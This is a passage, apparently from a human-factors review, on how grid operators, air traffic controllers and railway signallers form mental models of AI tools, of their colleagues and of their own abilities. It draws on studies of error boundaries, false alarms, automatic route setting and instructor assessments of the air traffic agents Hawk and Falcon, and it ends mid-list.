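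AI can also make it unclear whose intention lies behind a plan. When an experienced colleague proposes opening a coupler, an operator can guess what he is worried about and how he will react if the forecast changes. But if he has accepted a recommendation from software, he may have examined it for half an hour or just seen no reason to object. The operator sees the same plan, but her knowledge of how he works helps her much less when the plan came from software.

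The problem is worse if the software acts by itself. Procter and Rouncefield consider a future in which an AI agent controls a sector and a human controller supervises it. The controller next door would then have to know whether a coordination came from the agent or the person, and which of them would deal with a late change. Shortcuts she had developed with the supervising controller over several years might no longer be safe.

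Finally, two people may receive advice that makes sense separately but not together. Suppose a line between two control rooms has 50 MW of spare capacity tomorrow at noon. Software in the north recommends a plan that adds 30 MW to the line, and software in the south recommends one that adds 35 MW. Each plan fits within the spare capacity, but if both operators follow the advice,

30 + 35 = 65 MW,

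which is 15 MW too much. Neither program has made a calculation error. Each has assumed that the other control room will do nothing new. An operator who understands her own software but never asks what the neighbour's has recommended will not see the conflict. RWE's calculation in 2006 had a similar weakness, because it covered only RWE's own area.

### How it could strengthen the model

The same software could show how a decision would affect other people. In the example, a shared program could show both operators the total of 65 MW before either acts. A railway dispatcher thinking of holding a train for a connection could see which colleague would have to deal with the delay an hour later. These effects are hard to learn from experience because they appear on someone else's screen.

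After the 2006 disturbance, UCTE made recommendations that followed this reasoning, though they did not mention AI. It called for a platform that would show all its grid operators the state of the whole network in real time, and recommended that operators simulate failures outside their own areas and train together. Software that automatically sent every change in an outage time to all the companies affected would have removed one of the weaknesses that evening.

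Even when operators can see the effects of both plans, they still have to agree that one will go ahead. If both programs receive the total of 65 MW and withdraw their plans, the overloads that the plans were meant to relieve will remain. Each operator also needs to know whether the other's plan is an idea or a commitment. A display could mark the difference if people kept it up to date.

Operators who share a picture also share its errors. If the north and the south have separate forecasts, a disagreement between the forecasts may prompt a phone call. With one shared forecast, both operators could be wrong in the same way and be reassured by each other's agreement. NLR describes this risk for system failures.

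Researchers have begun to try such tools with several roles at once. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* describes simulations of ASTRA, a program that forecasts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes ways to resolve it. Flow managers, controllers and supervisors took part. The evaluation covered feasibility, human performance, capacity, efficiency, the environment and safety. A shared forecast could help each role anticipate what the others will do, but researchers would have to ask the participants to find out whether it does. The 2022 review criticises earlier studies for skipping this step. In one, researchers gave participants a shared display and treated the display itself as a shared model of the task.

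### Teams of human and digital controllers

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a digital air traffic controller that shares a sector with a human one. *Synergies in the Skies* (Gerdes and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each of them handles complete flights. This is meant to keep the human controller practised, because she still does every part of the job for her own aircraft. For this to work, the digital controller has to fit in with how she organises the traffic.

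The paper calls the software's representation of this a "mental model", but it is something much narrower than a person's. The software builds and uses it in four steps:

1. It takes past flight paths through the sector, finds where they cross and groups nearby crossings together. The links between these groups form a network of the routes that controllers prefer, which may differ from the official one.
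2. It compares the current traffic with several such networks and selects the closest.
3. When two aircraft are in conflict, it generates alternative routes, such as the shortest, the one most like the original and the one that best follows the preferred network.
4. It scores these for complexity and for the risk of new conflicts, then offers them to the human controller or chooses one itself.

Gerdes and colleagues worked through an example with 432 flights from the early hours of 1 May 2017. Controllers had already resolved the real conflicts, so the researchers created new ones by moving an aircraft to a different height. For one conflict the software chose a detour along the preferred network, and for the other a route close to the original.

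The method assumes that past routes reflect how controllers think. These routes show where controllers sent aircraft, but not why, or what the controller at the next screen intends to do now. The example involved no human controllers and did not measure any shared mental model. A trial with ten controllers was still to come.

*Collaborative Air Traffic Control* (Gerdes, Wüstenbecker and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop in which eight controllers preferred solutions like those a human would choose. This preference is sensible because a controller could then use what she knows about human colleagues to predict the software. The similarity could also mislead her into expecting the software to know everything a human colleague would. The workshop collected opinions and did not test how well such a team works.

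DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations, human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and describes the result as safe and efficient. This measured increase in traffic does not show whether the controllers understood their human colleagues better or worse than before.

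That question matters because DLR intends the system to "enable single-controller operations". At present, two people usually work a sector together, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*. In the UK, one of them is a planner, who works with controllers to coordinate aircraft moving between adjacent sectors. If software replaces the second person, the remaining controller may have to coordinate with her human neighbours herself or leave that to a program they have never worked beside. Trainees would also lose the experienced colleague from whom they now learn how the people in the next sector like to work.

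## The model of the AI

An operator uses her model of the AI to decide whether to act on a recommendation, check it first or set it aside. Knowing how the software works inside is useful only as far as it helps her decide. For example, an operator who has never read about the search method in GridOptions might have noticed that its plans are poor whenever the wind forecast changes overnight, and a colleague who could write out the method might not know this.

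### How operators learn what an AI can do

Operators learn some of what they know about the AI from training. One sentence in a manual, such as "this version never proposes redispatch", can spare an operator months of working it out from examples. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such statements behaviour descriptions, which are details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Developers can write them only after finding the AI's weak spots through testing.

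A single accuracy figure is much less informative, but it still affects trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomised experiments in which laypeople learned a model's stated accuracy and then saw how it did in practice. The stated figure still influenced their trust after they had seen the model do well, but it hardly mattered once they had seen it do badly. So if a control-room tool seldom fails visibly, a figure from the training course could influence operators for years.

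Operators also learn by watching what happens after the software gives advice. They fill the gaps by analogy with people or older tools, and both analogies can mislead. A colleague who solves difficult congestion problems can almost certainly solve easy ones, because she learned those first. Software doesn't learn in that order, and Kelly and colleagues note that an AI can have blind spots even when its overall performance matches or exceeds a person's. People who expect an AI to be about equally good at everything, as the trivia players in their study tended to, are likely to miss these blind spots.

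Operators can trust a new tool too much because an older one has proved reliable. For example, an operator who has found a power-flow program dependable for years may place the same trust in an AI recommendation shown beside its results on the same screen, although the recommendation also depends on a forecast and on which actions the developers chose to include. Operators can also pass such beliefs on to colleagues. UK controllers swap tips about when to double-check their tools, so one person's mistaken analogy could spread to a whole shift.

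### Why outcomes teach operators so little

Operators would eventually correct these beliefs by watching the software if its errors were frequent and easy to see. Suppose a tool makes one recommendation per shift, and one in 500 contains a serious error. An operator who works 200 shifts a year has a 67% chance of seeing no serious errors that year. Five operators would see about two between them, so they would learn faster if they told each other about the errors they saw. A long run of good advice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right.

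Delay makes it harder to learn from errors. An operator who accepts a plan for tomorrow may be off duty when her colleagues carry it out. If the plan works badly, they may not tell her, and they may not know whether the plan or the weather forecast behind it was at fault.

The operator's own actions can also hide whether the software was right. If it predicts an overload at noon and she reduces the flow at eleven, the line stays within its limit at noon whether or not the prediction was right. An operator who follows every warning will notice the overloads that the software misses but will never discover a false warning. She could do so by ignoring some warnings, but nobody would allow that on a real grid. In a simulator, she can replay the day without her action and see whether the line would have overloaded.

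### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as a function that returns "true" when the AI's output is the correct action and "false" otherwise. The operator's mental model is a similar function that returns "true" when she trusts the AI. Where the two functions differ, she either accepts bad advice or rejects good advice.

Knowing the boundary can make a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone. Suppose 80 of every 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI is right in 98% of the routine cases and 58% of the unusual ones:

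80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.58 = 78.4 + 11.6 = 90 correct.

An operator is right in 75% of the unusual cases. If she overrides the AI in those cases and nowhere else, the total becomes

78.4 + 20 × 0.75 = 78.4 + 15 = 93.4 correct.

Errors fall from 10 to 6.6 in every 100 cases, even though the AI has not improved. The operator does not need to know why the AI does poorly on unusual cases, but she must recognise them, and she must be right in thinking that she handles them better than the AI does.

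The benefit shrinks if she misjudges which cases are unusual. Suppose she is right in 90% of routine cases but mistakes 20 of the 80 routine cases for unusual ones. She then overrides the AI in those 20 as well and loses 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 correct decisions, which lowers the total to 91.8. If she instead recognises only half of the unusual cases, the total is 91.7. Either mistake removes about half of the improvement. If she ignored the AI, she would get only 87 right.

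Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how people find the boundary between what an AI gets right and what it gets wrong. Crowd workers inspected objects on an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Workers could accept the label or press "compute" to get the correct answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earned nothing for computing. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

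Most workers gradually learned when to override Marvin, the AI. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made another mistake on a red one before overriding it on all small circles. Her mental model had been too narrow. Other workers might form one that is too broad and override Marvin on all small objects.

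Workers scored higher when a single rule, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when there were two separate rules. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. With the number of features fixed, scores rose when the rule had more conditions and so described a narrower set of errors. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can produce different results depending on which cases they get wrong.

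Randomness did more damage. Workers still improved when Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50%. The payments may explain part of this. For an object outside the rule, accepting the label now earned an average of only

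0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

instead of 4 cents, so workers had much less to gain by accepting it.

An AI's errors can look random to an operator even if they follow a strict pattern. Suppose the AI fails whenever two measurements are both high, but the operator's display shows only one of them. When that measurement is high, she sees the AI sometimes work and sometimes fail for no visible reason.

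The game shows clearly that people can learn an error boundary, but it leaves out the knowledge of the network that a control-room operator could use to judge a plan. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, though some of those removed may have tried and failed to learn the boundary. The researchers inferred the workers' mental models from what the workers accepted and rejected. Little later research has addressed this question, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies compare different patterns of AI error.

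People who know where an AI fails can sometimes change the situation to suit it instead of overriding it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had made an AI fail under specific conditions, for example when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who knew this could lure the enemy elsewhere with their own units and then let the AI fight. Similarly, a grid operator who knows that a tool handles at most three open couplers could close a fourth before asking it for a plan, if the grid allows it. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may sometimes be a better partner than a more capable one whose failures are hard to predict.

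### How a better AI can make the team worse

An operator may know where the AI errs, but a software update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that an AI with 95% accuracy is reliable for elderly patients. The developers replace it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Until she notices, the doctor will keep trusting it for those patients.

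The researchers tested this in the Marvin game. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new version introduced no new errors. It might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, for example, so what they had learned was still safe to rely on. These workers scored higher than they would have without the update. For others, the new version failed on objects that the old one had got right. Because these workers had to learn the boundary again, they scored lower than workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

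The payments in the game show how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker knows exactly which 80 of 100 objects the old Marvin gets right. She accepts those and computes the rest, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new Marvin gets 85 right, but eight of the original 80 are now wrong. If she carries on as before, she earns

72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 288 − 128 = 160 cents.

Her earnings halve even though Marvin has improved. If the update had introduced no new errors, she would have kept her 320 cents without learning anything, and could have reached 340 by learning about Marvin's five new successes.

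Bansal and colleagues measure the difference with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9. Compatibility can be much lower in real updates. The researchers trained programs to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or patients would die in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

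Developers can reduce this problem by changing what the program learns to avoid. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the program's answers are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = L + λD.

D counts only the new version's errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets their weight. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant a larger loss. GridOptions does not learn from past data, so this remedy doesn't apply to it directly. Its error boundary can still move, for instance if a new version covers more substations or weighs the competing aims differently. Operators would then need to know which of their old checks are still worth making.

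### How often an alarm is right

Air traffic controllers have little experience with software that recommends actions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) reports that the tools in use identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest actions. The best evidence about how controllers respond to software that can be wrong therefore comes from alarms.

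How often an alarm is right depends on more than the quality of the software. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of conflicts and goes off in 2% of cases without one. It sounds excellent. But if a conflict occurs in only one case out of 500, then 50,000 cases contain 100 conflicts, and the alarm goes off for 95 of them. It also goes off in 2% of the other 49,900 cases, or 998 times. The chance that a particular alarm is right is

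95 ÷ (95 + 998) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which combines how common an event is with how reliably a signal detects it:

P(conflict | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.002) ÷ (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998).

If conflicts occurred in one case out of 20, the same alarm would be right 71% of the time. A controller who moves from a busy sector to a quiet one could therefore conclude that the software has got worse when only the traffic has changed. The alarm is also more useful than the 9% might lead her to think, because when it stays silent, the chance of a conflict is only about one in 10,000.

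Alarms in real operations also produce many false or unnecessary alerts, though researchers count them in different ways. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the duration of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts were unnecessary in American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The figure was 44% for conflict alerts around airports and 91% for altitude warnings in en-route centres. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false.

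Controllers who get many false alarms seem likely to start ignoring alarms, an effect researchers call "cry wolf". *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in records of aircraft movements around 495 conflict alerts from real operations. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

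This last finding probably explains the others. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves, so they could judge an alert by looking at the two aircraft instead of relying on the alarm's track record. The finding also makes a missing response hard to interpret, because the controller may be ignoring the alarm or may have already dealt with the problem. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

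Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert software substantially, except to help with conflicts that are hard to picture. In those conflicts, controllers complied less with the alerts and relied more on the system, which in alarm research usually means taking silence as a sign that all is well. A wrong model of the alarm would do the most harm in these cases, because controllers are least likely to correct it from their own view of the traffic.

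The result may not hold elsewhere. The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* used records from five centres, which is a small number for comparing false-alert rates, and none had a rate near the one in West Africa. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a laboratory test of cockpit alerts, student pilots did comply less as false alerts became more common. They also had to do a tracking task, which left them less attention for checking the traffic. Wickens and colleagues also recorded only what controllers did, so a controller who checked every alert might still have had a poor opinion of the alarm.

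### Signallers and automatic route setting

Railway signallers in Britain have worked for decades with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which goes first when they compete for the same track. ARS does not show in advance which route it will choose. Suppose a late express and a punctual freight train approach the same junction, and the signaller wants the express to go first. If she expects ARS to choose the freight train, she has to set the express's route herself before ARS acts. If she predicts wrongly, she either does unnecessary work or finds the freight train already in the way.

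Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), compared ARS with two lower levels of automation in a realistic simulator. Expert signallers either set every route by hand, used a system that sent all trains along a fixed path until they changed it, or worked with ARS. Their workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption. With ARS, results also varied least between signallers. The middle level brought much of the benefit and could be simpler and less expensive than ARS.

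This is good evidence that ARS helps signallers, but not that they understood it, because Balfe and colleagues did not test whether signallers could predict its choices. Their earlier interviews and observations suggest that many could not, because the system's complexity limited signallers' ability to understand it and work with it. Those signallers had less physical work, but may have had more mental work because they had to anticipate what ARS would do.

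Field observations published in 2018 support the idea that understanding matters. Researchers watched experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each and gave them a questionnaire about trust. Even when conditions at their workstations were similar, some signallers intervened often while others mostly let ARS run. The strongest factor in their trust was how well they felt they understood ARS, whereas laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is. A likely reason is that any system in daily use on a railway has to be fairly reliable, so signallers differ more in how well they can predict it.

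The questionnaire measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS, but a signaller can be confident and still be wrong about the rules it follows. Researchers could test their actual understanding by showing them a junction with two approaching trains and asking which one ARS would send first.

### Telling people how the AI errs

If operators learn the error boundary slowly from experience, telling them where it lies seems sensible. Narayanan and Feigh tested this in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025) with 80 crowd workers, who decided where to send food and a generator after a storm. Two AI agents each suggested a location and summarised flooding and no-go areas in a map. Each agent was right half the time. Half of the participants always saw two identical maps, which were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. The other half saw conflicting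 maps, with the error alternating between the agents. Within each half, the researchers told only some participants how the agents processed information and why they erred.

The participants who received this information decided faster, looked at fewer maps and agreed with the agents more often. They did not become better at accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Since the agents were right only half the time, this suggests that about half of the additional suggestions they accepted were wrong. Narayanan and Feigh interpret the result more favourably, as greater acceptance without blind compliance.

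When the maps conflicted, participants who had been given no explanation made better decisions on average. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made these participants more vigilant, while the explanation at first gave the others an "illusion of understanding". They expect the explanation to help over time, because participants who received it improved by about 1.0 percentage point per task, compared with about 0.6 for those who didn't. But both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance, and 12 tasks are too few to show what would happen over months.

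The experiment gives reason not to assume that correct information about an AI leads to better decisions. It is weaker evidence of what an experienced operator would do, because the participants were new to the task, faced no serious consequences if they were wrong, and worked with agents too unreliable for any control room. The researchers also did not test whether participants could predict the agents' errors after reading about them.

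In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), 90 people decided whether a probe should land on Mars. An AI advised them correctly in 60% of cases but failed under one weather condition, which they had to discover themselves. Participants who could see the weather and other conditions accepted wrong advice less often, but those with the most information still accepted it about 40% of the time.

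Srivastava and colleagues believe that this information improved participants' mental models of the AI. They may be right, but participants might also have rejected bad advice simply because they could see that landing was dangerous. Participants had only ten landings to connect the AI's failures with the weather. A prediction test could have separated the two explanations.

### Instructors assess two AI agents

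Experts can find an AI's weaknesses by assessing it, without waiting for accidents. Instructors at NATS, the UK air traffic service, assessed two agents from Project Bluebird in tests that Carvell and colleagues published in January 2026. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet safety requirements. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen, taken from the basic course for trainee controllers. An instructor watched and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then gave each agent a pass (satisfactory) or a fail (unsatisfactory) in each competency.

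| Agent and date of test | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Falcon, January 2025 | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The safety grades are the most instructive. The instructors failed Falcon because it did not always ensure separation, although it never let two aircraft come too close. Someone who watched only the outcomes would have called it safe. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, for example by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below another aircraft. An agent that instead relies on predicting that two aircraft will just miss each other may keep them apart in every exercise but still let them come too close when a pilot responds late. Hawk had the same weakness. The assessor listed one unsafe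 clearance and six failures to ensure separation, although the aircraft always stayed far enough apart.

The instructors' judgements were reasonably consistent. At least seven of them independently scored each of 19 exercises, some controlled by trainees and others by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, and they agreed as well about agents as about people. This suggests that controllers can use the standards they apply to each other to describe where an AI is weak. The study didn't test whether they can predict its next mistake. The assessment also left out communication and human factors, which would both matter to a controller working beside such an agent.

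Such a description can quickly go out of date, as Hawk's second test shows. In January, Hawk failed to bring several aircraft to the heights agreed with neighbouring sectors. The developers changed its rules, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed height. A controller who had learned about Hawk in January would be checking for a fault that no longer appeared in the exercises, but would still need to watch for instructions that do not guarantee separation.

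## The operator's model of their own abilities

An operator uses her self-model to decide when to override the software, when to ask for help and when to hand a task to someone else. To make these decisions, she needs to know how likely she is to be right about the case in front of her, and whether the software or a colleague would do better. The awareness of strengths and weaknesses that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, such as "I am good at congestion", is too general for this. The best operator in the room at relieving overloads may still need to call a specialist about an unfamiliar voltage problem.

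### When to override the AI

If an operator and an AI disagree, and a mistake would be equally serious whoever made it, she should accept the AI's advice when the AI is more likely to be right than she is. Otherwise she should follow her own judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes appropriate reliance in nearly the same terms. Cases where she and the AI agree don't affect the comparison, because the decision is the same either way.

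She has to apply this rule to each kind of case, not to her overall record. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the operator was right less often than the AI overall. But in the 20 unusual cases she was right 75% of the time and the AI 58%, so overriding it in those cases raised the number of correct decisions from 90 to 93.4.

Now imagine that her accuracy in unusual cases has fallen to 50% over several years without her noticing. She still overrides the AI in all 20, and the total becomes

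78.4 + 20 × 0.50 = 88.4 correct.

Accepting every recommendation would give 90. Her overrides used to prevent errors and now add to them, although neither the AI nor her knowledge of it has changed.

She only needs to know whether her accuracy is above or below the AI's 58%. If it had fallen to 65% while she still believed it was 75%, she would still be right to override, because overriding would give 78.4 + 13 = 91.4 correct decisions and accepting everything would give 90. Underconfidence can also reduce the number of correct decisions. An operator who is still right 75% of the time but thinks she is down to 50% will accept everything and get 90 right instead of 93.4. She loses 3.4 correct decisions, more than the 1.6 the overconfident operator loses. Training that only makes operators doubt themselves could therefore do more harm than good.

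The rule changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Say the AI predicts that a line will stay within its limit and the operator expects an overload. She gives the AI a 90% chance of being right. An unnecessary precaution costs 1 unit, and an overload that nobody prevented costs 20. The average costs are

accept: 0.10 × 20 = 2.0

override: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9.

She should take the precaution even though she thinks the AI is probably right. A supervisor who judged her by how often her overrides turned out to be necessary would count this sensible decision against her.

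### Trust and self-confidence

People seem to compare the software's ability with their own, but they have to rely on their own estimates of both. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants could run three controllers by hand or leave them on automatic. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published an article on this work under the same title in 1994.

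Faults in the plant reduced trust gradually, over several trials. Trust alone was not enough to explain how people divided the work between themselves and the automation, but trust and self-confidence together corresponded to that division. A statistical model that combined the two with each person's general preference for manual or automatic control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Those figures do not measure the effect of self-confidence alone. The model also used earlier values to predict later ones, so its predictions would have looked better when people left a controller as it was. A further experiment found the same pattern with different faults, and the general preferences matched people's attitudes to automation.

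Participants in this research rate their own self-confidence, and a person can give a high rating without being good at the task. If operators on a real network decide the same way, misjudging their own abilities will directly change how often they use the software.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the idea again in three experiments. In the first, a warehouse management task, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not lower their self-confidence either. In the second, a task of detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the third, use depended on how demanding the work felt and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

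This is a poor substitute for the rule, because the effort a task takes does not always reflect how accurately the operator does it. An air traffic controller may find a busy sector exhausting and still handle it better than the software would. A grid operator may find an unusual overload easy because she has not noticed what is unusual about it, and she will then have no reason to ask for help.

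### People who overestimate themselves

A study by He and colleagues examined what happens when people misjudge how well they are doing. The researchers analysed 249 online participants' answers to four-option logical reasoning questions, after excluding 65 other people who had failed attention checks. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help, and the researchers grouped them by whether that estimate was too low, correct or too high. The table gives averages for the first set.

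| Participants' estimate | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Kept own answer when right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| correct | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on AI. Participants who overestimated their scores rejected more advice, including good advice. But they were no better than the others at resisting bad advice, as the last column shows, so too much faith in their own answers can't fully explain the result.

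The way the researchers formed the groups also makes the result hard to interpret. If every participant estimates their own score at four out of six, which they would get by always following the AI, someone who rejects its advice and scores two counts as overestimating herself, while someone who scores five counts as underestimating herself, even though both gave the same estimate. The first participant's low reliance on the AI made her estimate too high, rather than a high estimate causing her to rely on it less. With only six questions, luck has a similar effect, because an unlucky participant is more likely to have estimated above her score.

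A tutorial showed some participants the right answers and why their own were wrong. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates then fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. However, the participants who had underestimated themselves now got only 55% of answers right, down from 73%, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given those who had underestimated themselves an illusion of superiority over the AI. Luck may again be a simpler explanation, because people with unusually high scores in one short test tend to score lower in the next, and people with unusually low scores tend to score higher. Across all participants, scores on the second set did not differ significantly between those who had the tutorial and those who didn't.

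Across both sets, participants got 56.9% of answers right and the AI got 66.7%, so on average participants would have done better by accepting every AI answer. That comparison does not depend on how the researchers formed the groups, and it is stronger evidence that participants misapplied the rule.

### Doing better with AI and misjudging by how much

People can also do better with an AI and still overestimate how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 online participants in the United States worked through 20 problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and they had to consult it at least once before answering. Afterwards, they estimated their own score, what they would have scored without help, and what ChatGPT would have scored alone.

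| | Participants' estimate | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| participant without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5, from a different group |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The 9.5 figure comes from 3,543 people who did the same problems unaided in an earlier study. If the two groups were similar, ChatGPT added about 3.5 correct answers, and participants overestimated their assisted score by about the same amount.

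Much of this error seems to come from participants' model of the AI rather than their model of themselves. They overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points and their own unaided score by about two. They correctly judged that ChatGPT was better, so if the researchers had given them a choice, relying on it would have been the right decision on average. But someone who thinks she has made three or four mistakes in 20 problems, when she has made seven, will probably stop checking too early.

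Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems. A course that teaches control room operators how a neural network learns could have the same weakness if it does not include practice in judging their own work.

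The study is limited as evidence about operators for two reasons. Its participants were new to the task, whereas a grid operator has years of results by which to judge her own ability. They also used a general chatbot, which produces fluent arguments for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. GridOptions gives an operator more to check because it shows calculated flows and alternative plans.

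### Noticing that a skill has faded

Operators can easily miss a decline in their own skills because the software keeps the results good. If an operator accepts every recommendation in the earlier example, 90% of decisions are right, whether she could handle 75% or 50% of the unusual cases alone. She also doesn't notice the remedies that no longer occur to her.

The few cases an operator handles alone are a poor guide to her accuracy. If she handles four unusual cases a year with 75% accuracy, she would get three right on average. If her accuracy has fallen to 50%, she still has a 31% chance of getting at least three right, so she could have an apparently normal year and conclude that nothing has changed.

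AI may make this worse. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a pattern called metacognitive laziness, in which people who get instant, fluent answers from an AI do not experience the difficulty that normally prompts them to check their own thinking. According to the review, novices are especially vulnerable. Part of its evidence comes from education.

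Other results are less worrying. Before they started, participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study expected to score 11.64 without ChatGPT. After working on 20 problems with its help, they estimated that they would score 11.61 without it. On average, they did not mistake the AI's help for an improvement in their own ability, but they also did not correct what was probably an overestimate.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 participants to predict their scores on a final test and compared the predictions with their actual scores, which could differ by up to six points. On average, people in a group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points, and people in a group with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53 points. The differences between the study's five groups were not statistically significant.

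For each participant, the study also measured the chance that they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5. The average was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant, again with no significant difference between the groups.

This ability could protect an operator whose average accuracy has fallen. Suppose she is right in half of the 20 unusual cases but can sort them by confidence. In the ten where she feels sure, she gets eight right, and in the other ten she gets two. If the AI is right 58% of the time in both groups, she can override it in the first ten and accept its advice in the rest:

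78.4 + 8 + 5.8 = 92.2 correct.

That is better than the 90 she would get by always accepting and almost as good as her result before her skill declined. An operator who can no longer trust her judgement in general may therefore still be right to override the AI in particular cases.

The participants in these studies did not lose a professional skill over several years, so the results can't show whether an operator would notice such a loss. A control room that regularly tests operators with the tool switched off could find out by asking them before each test how many cases they expect to solve. If their scores fell from year to year and their predictions stayed the same, their self-models would be out of date.

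### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The figures on overestimation from He and Fernandes come from 495 online participants solving logic problems. The European project MUFASA instead studied working air traffic controllers. It recorded how they solved conflicts between aircraft and later showed them some of their own solutions as if a machine had produced them.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes the first experiment, with 16 controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve worked on aircraft en route, three were near the end of their training for that job and one worked in a tower. They had an average of only two and a half years' experience. The experiment had two stages:

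1. Controllers worked through two-minute scenarios without advice. Each contained one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers rotated each traffic pattern and renamed its entry and exit points, so that controllers would meet the same conflict four times without recognising it.
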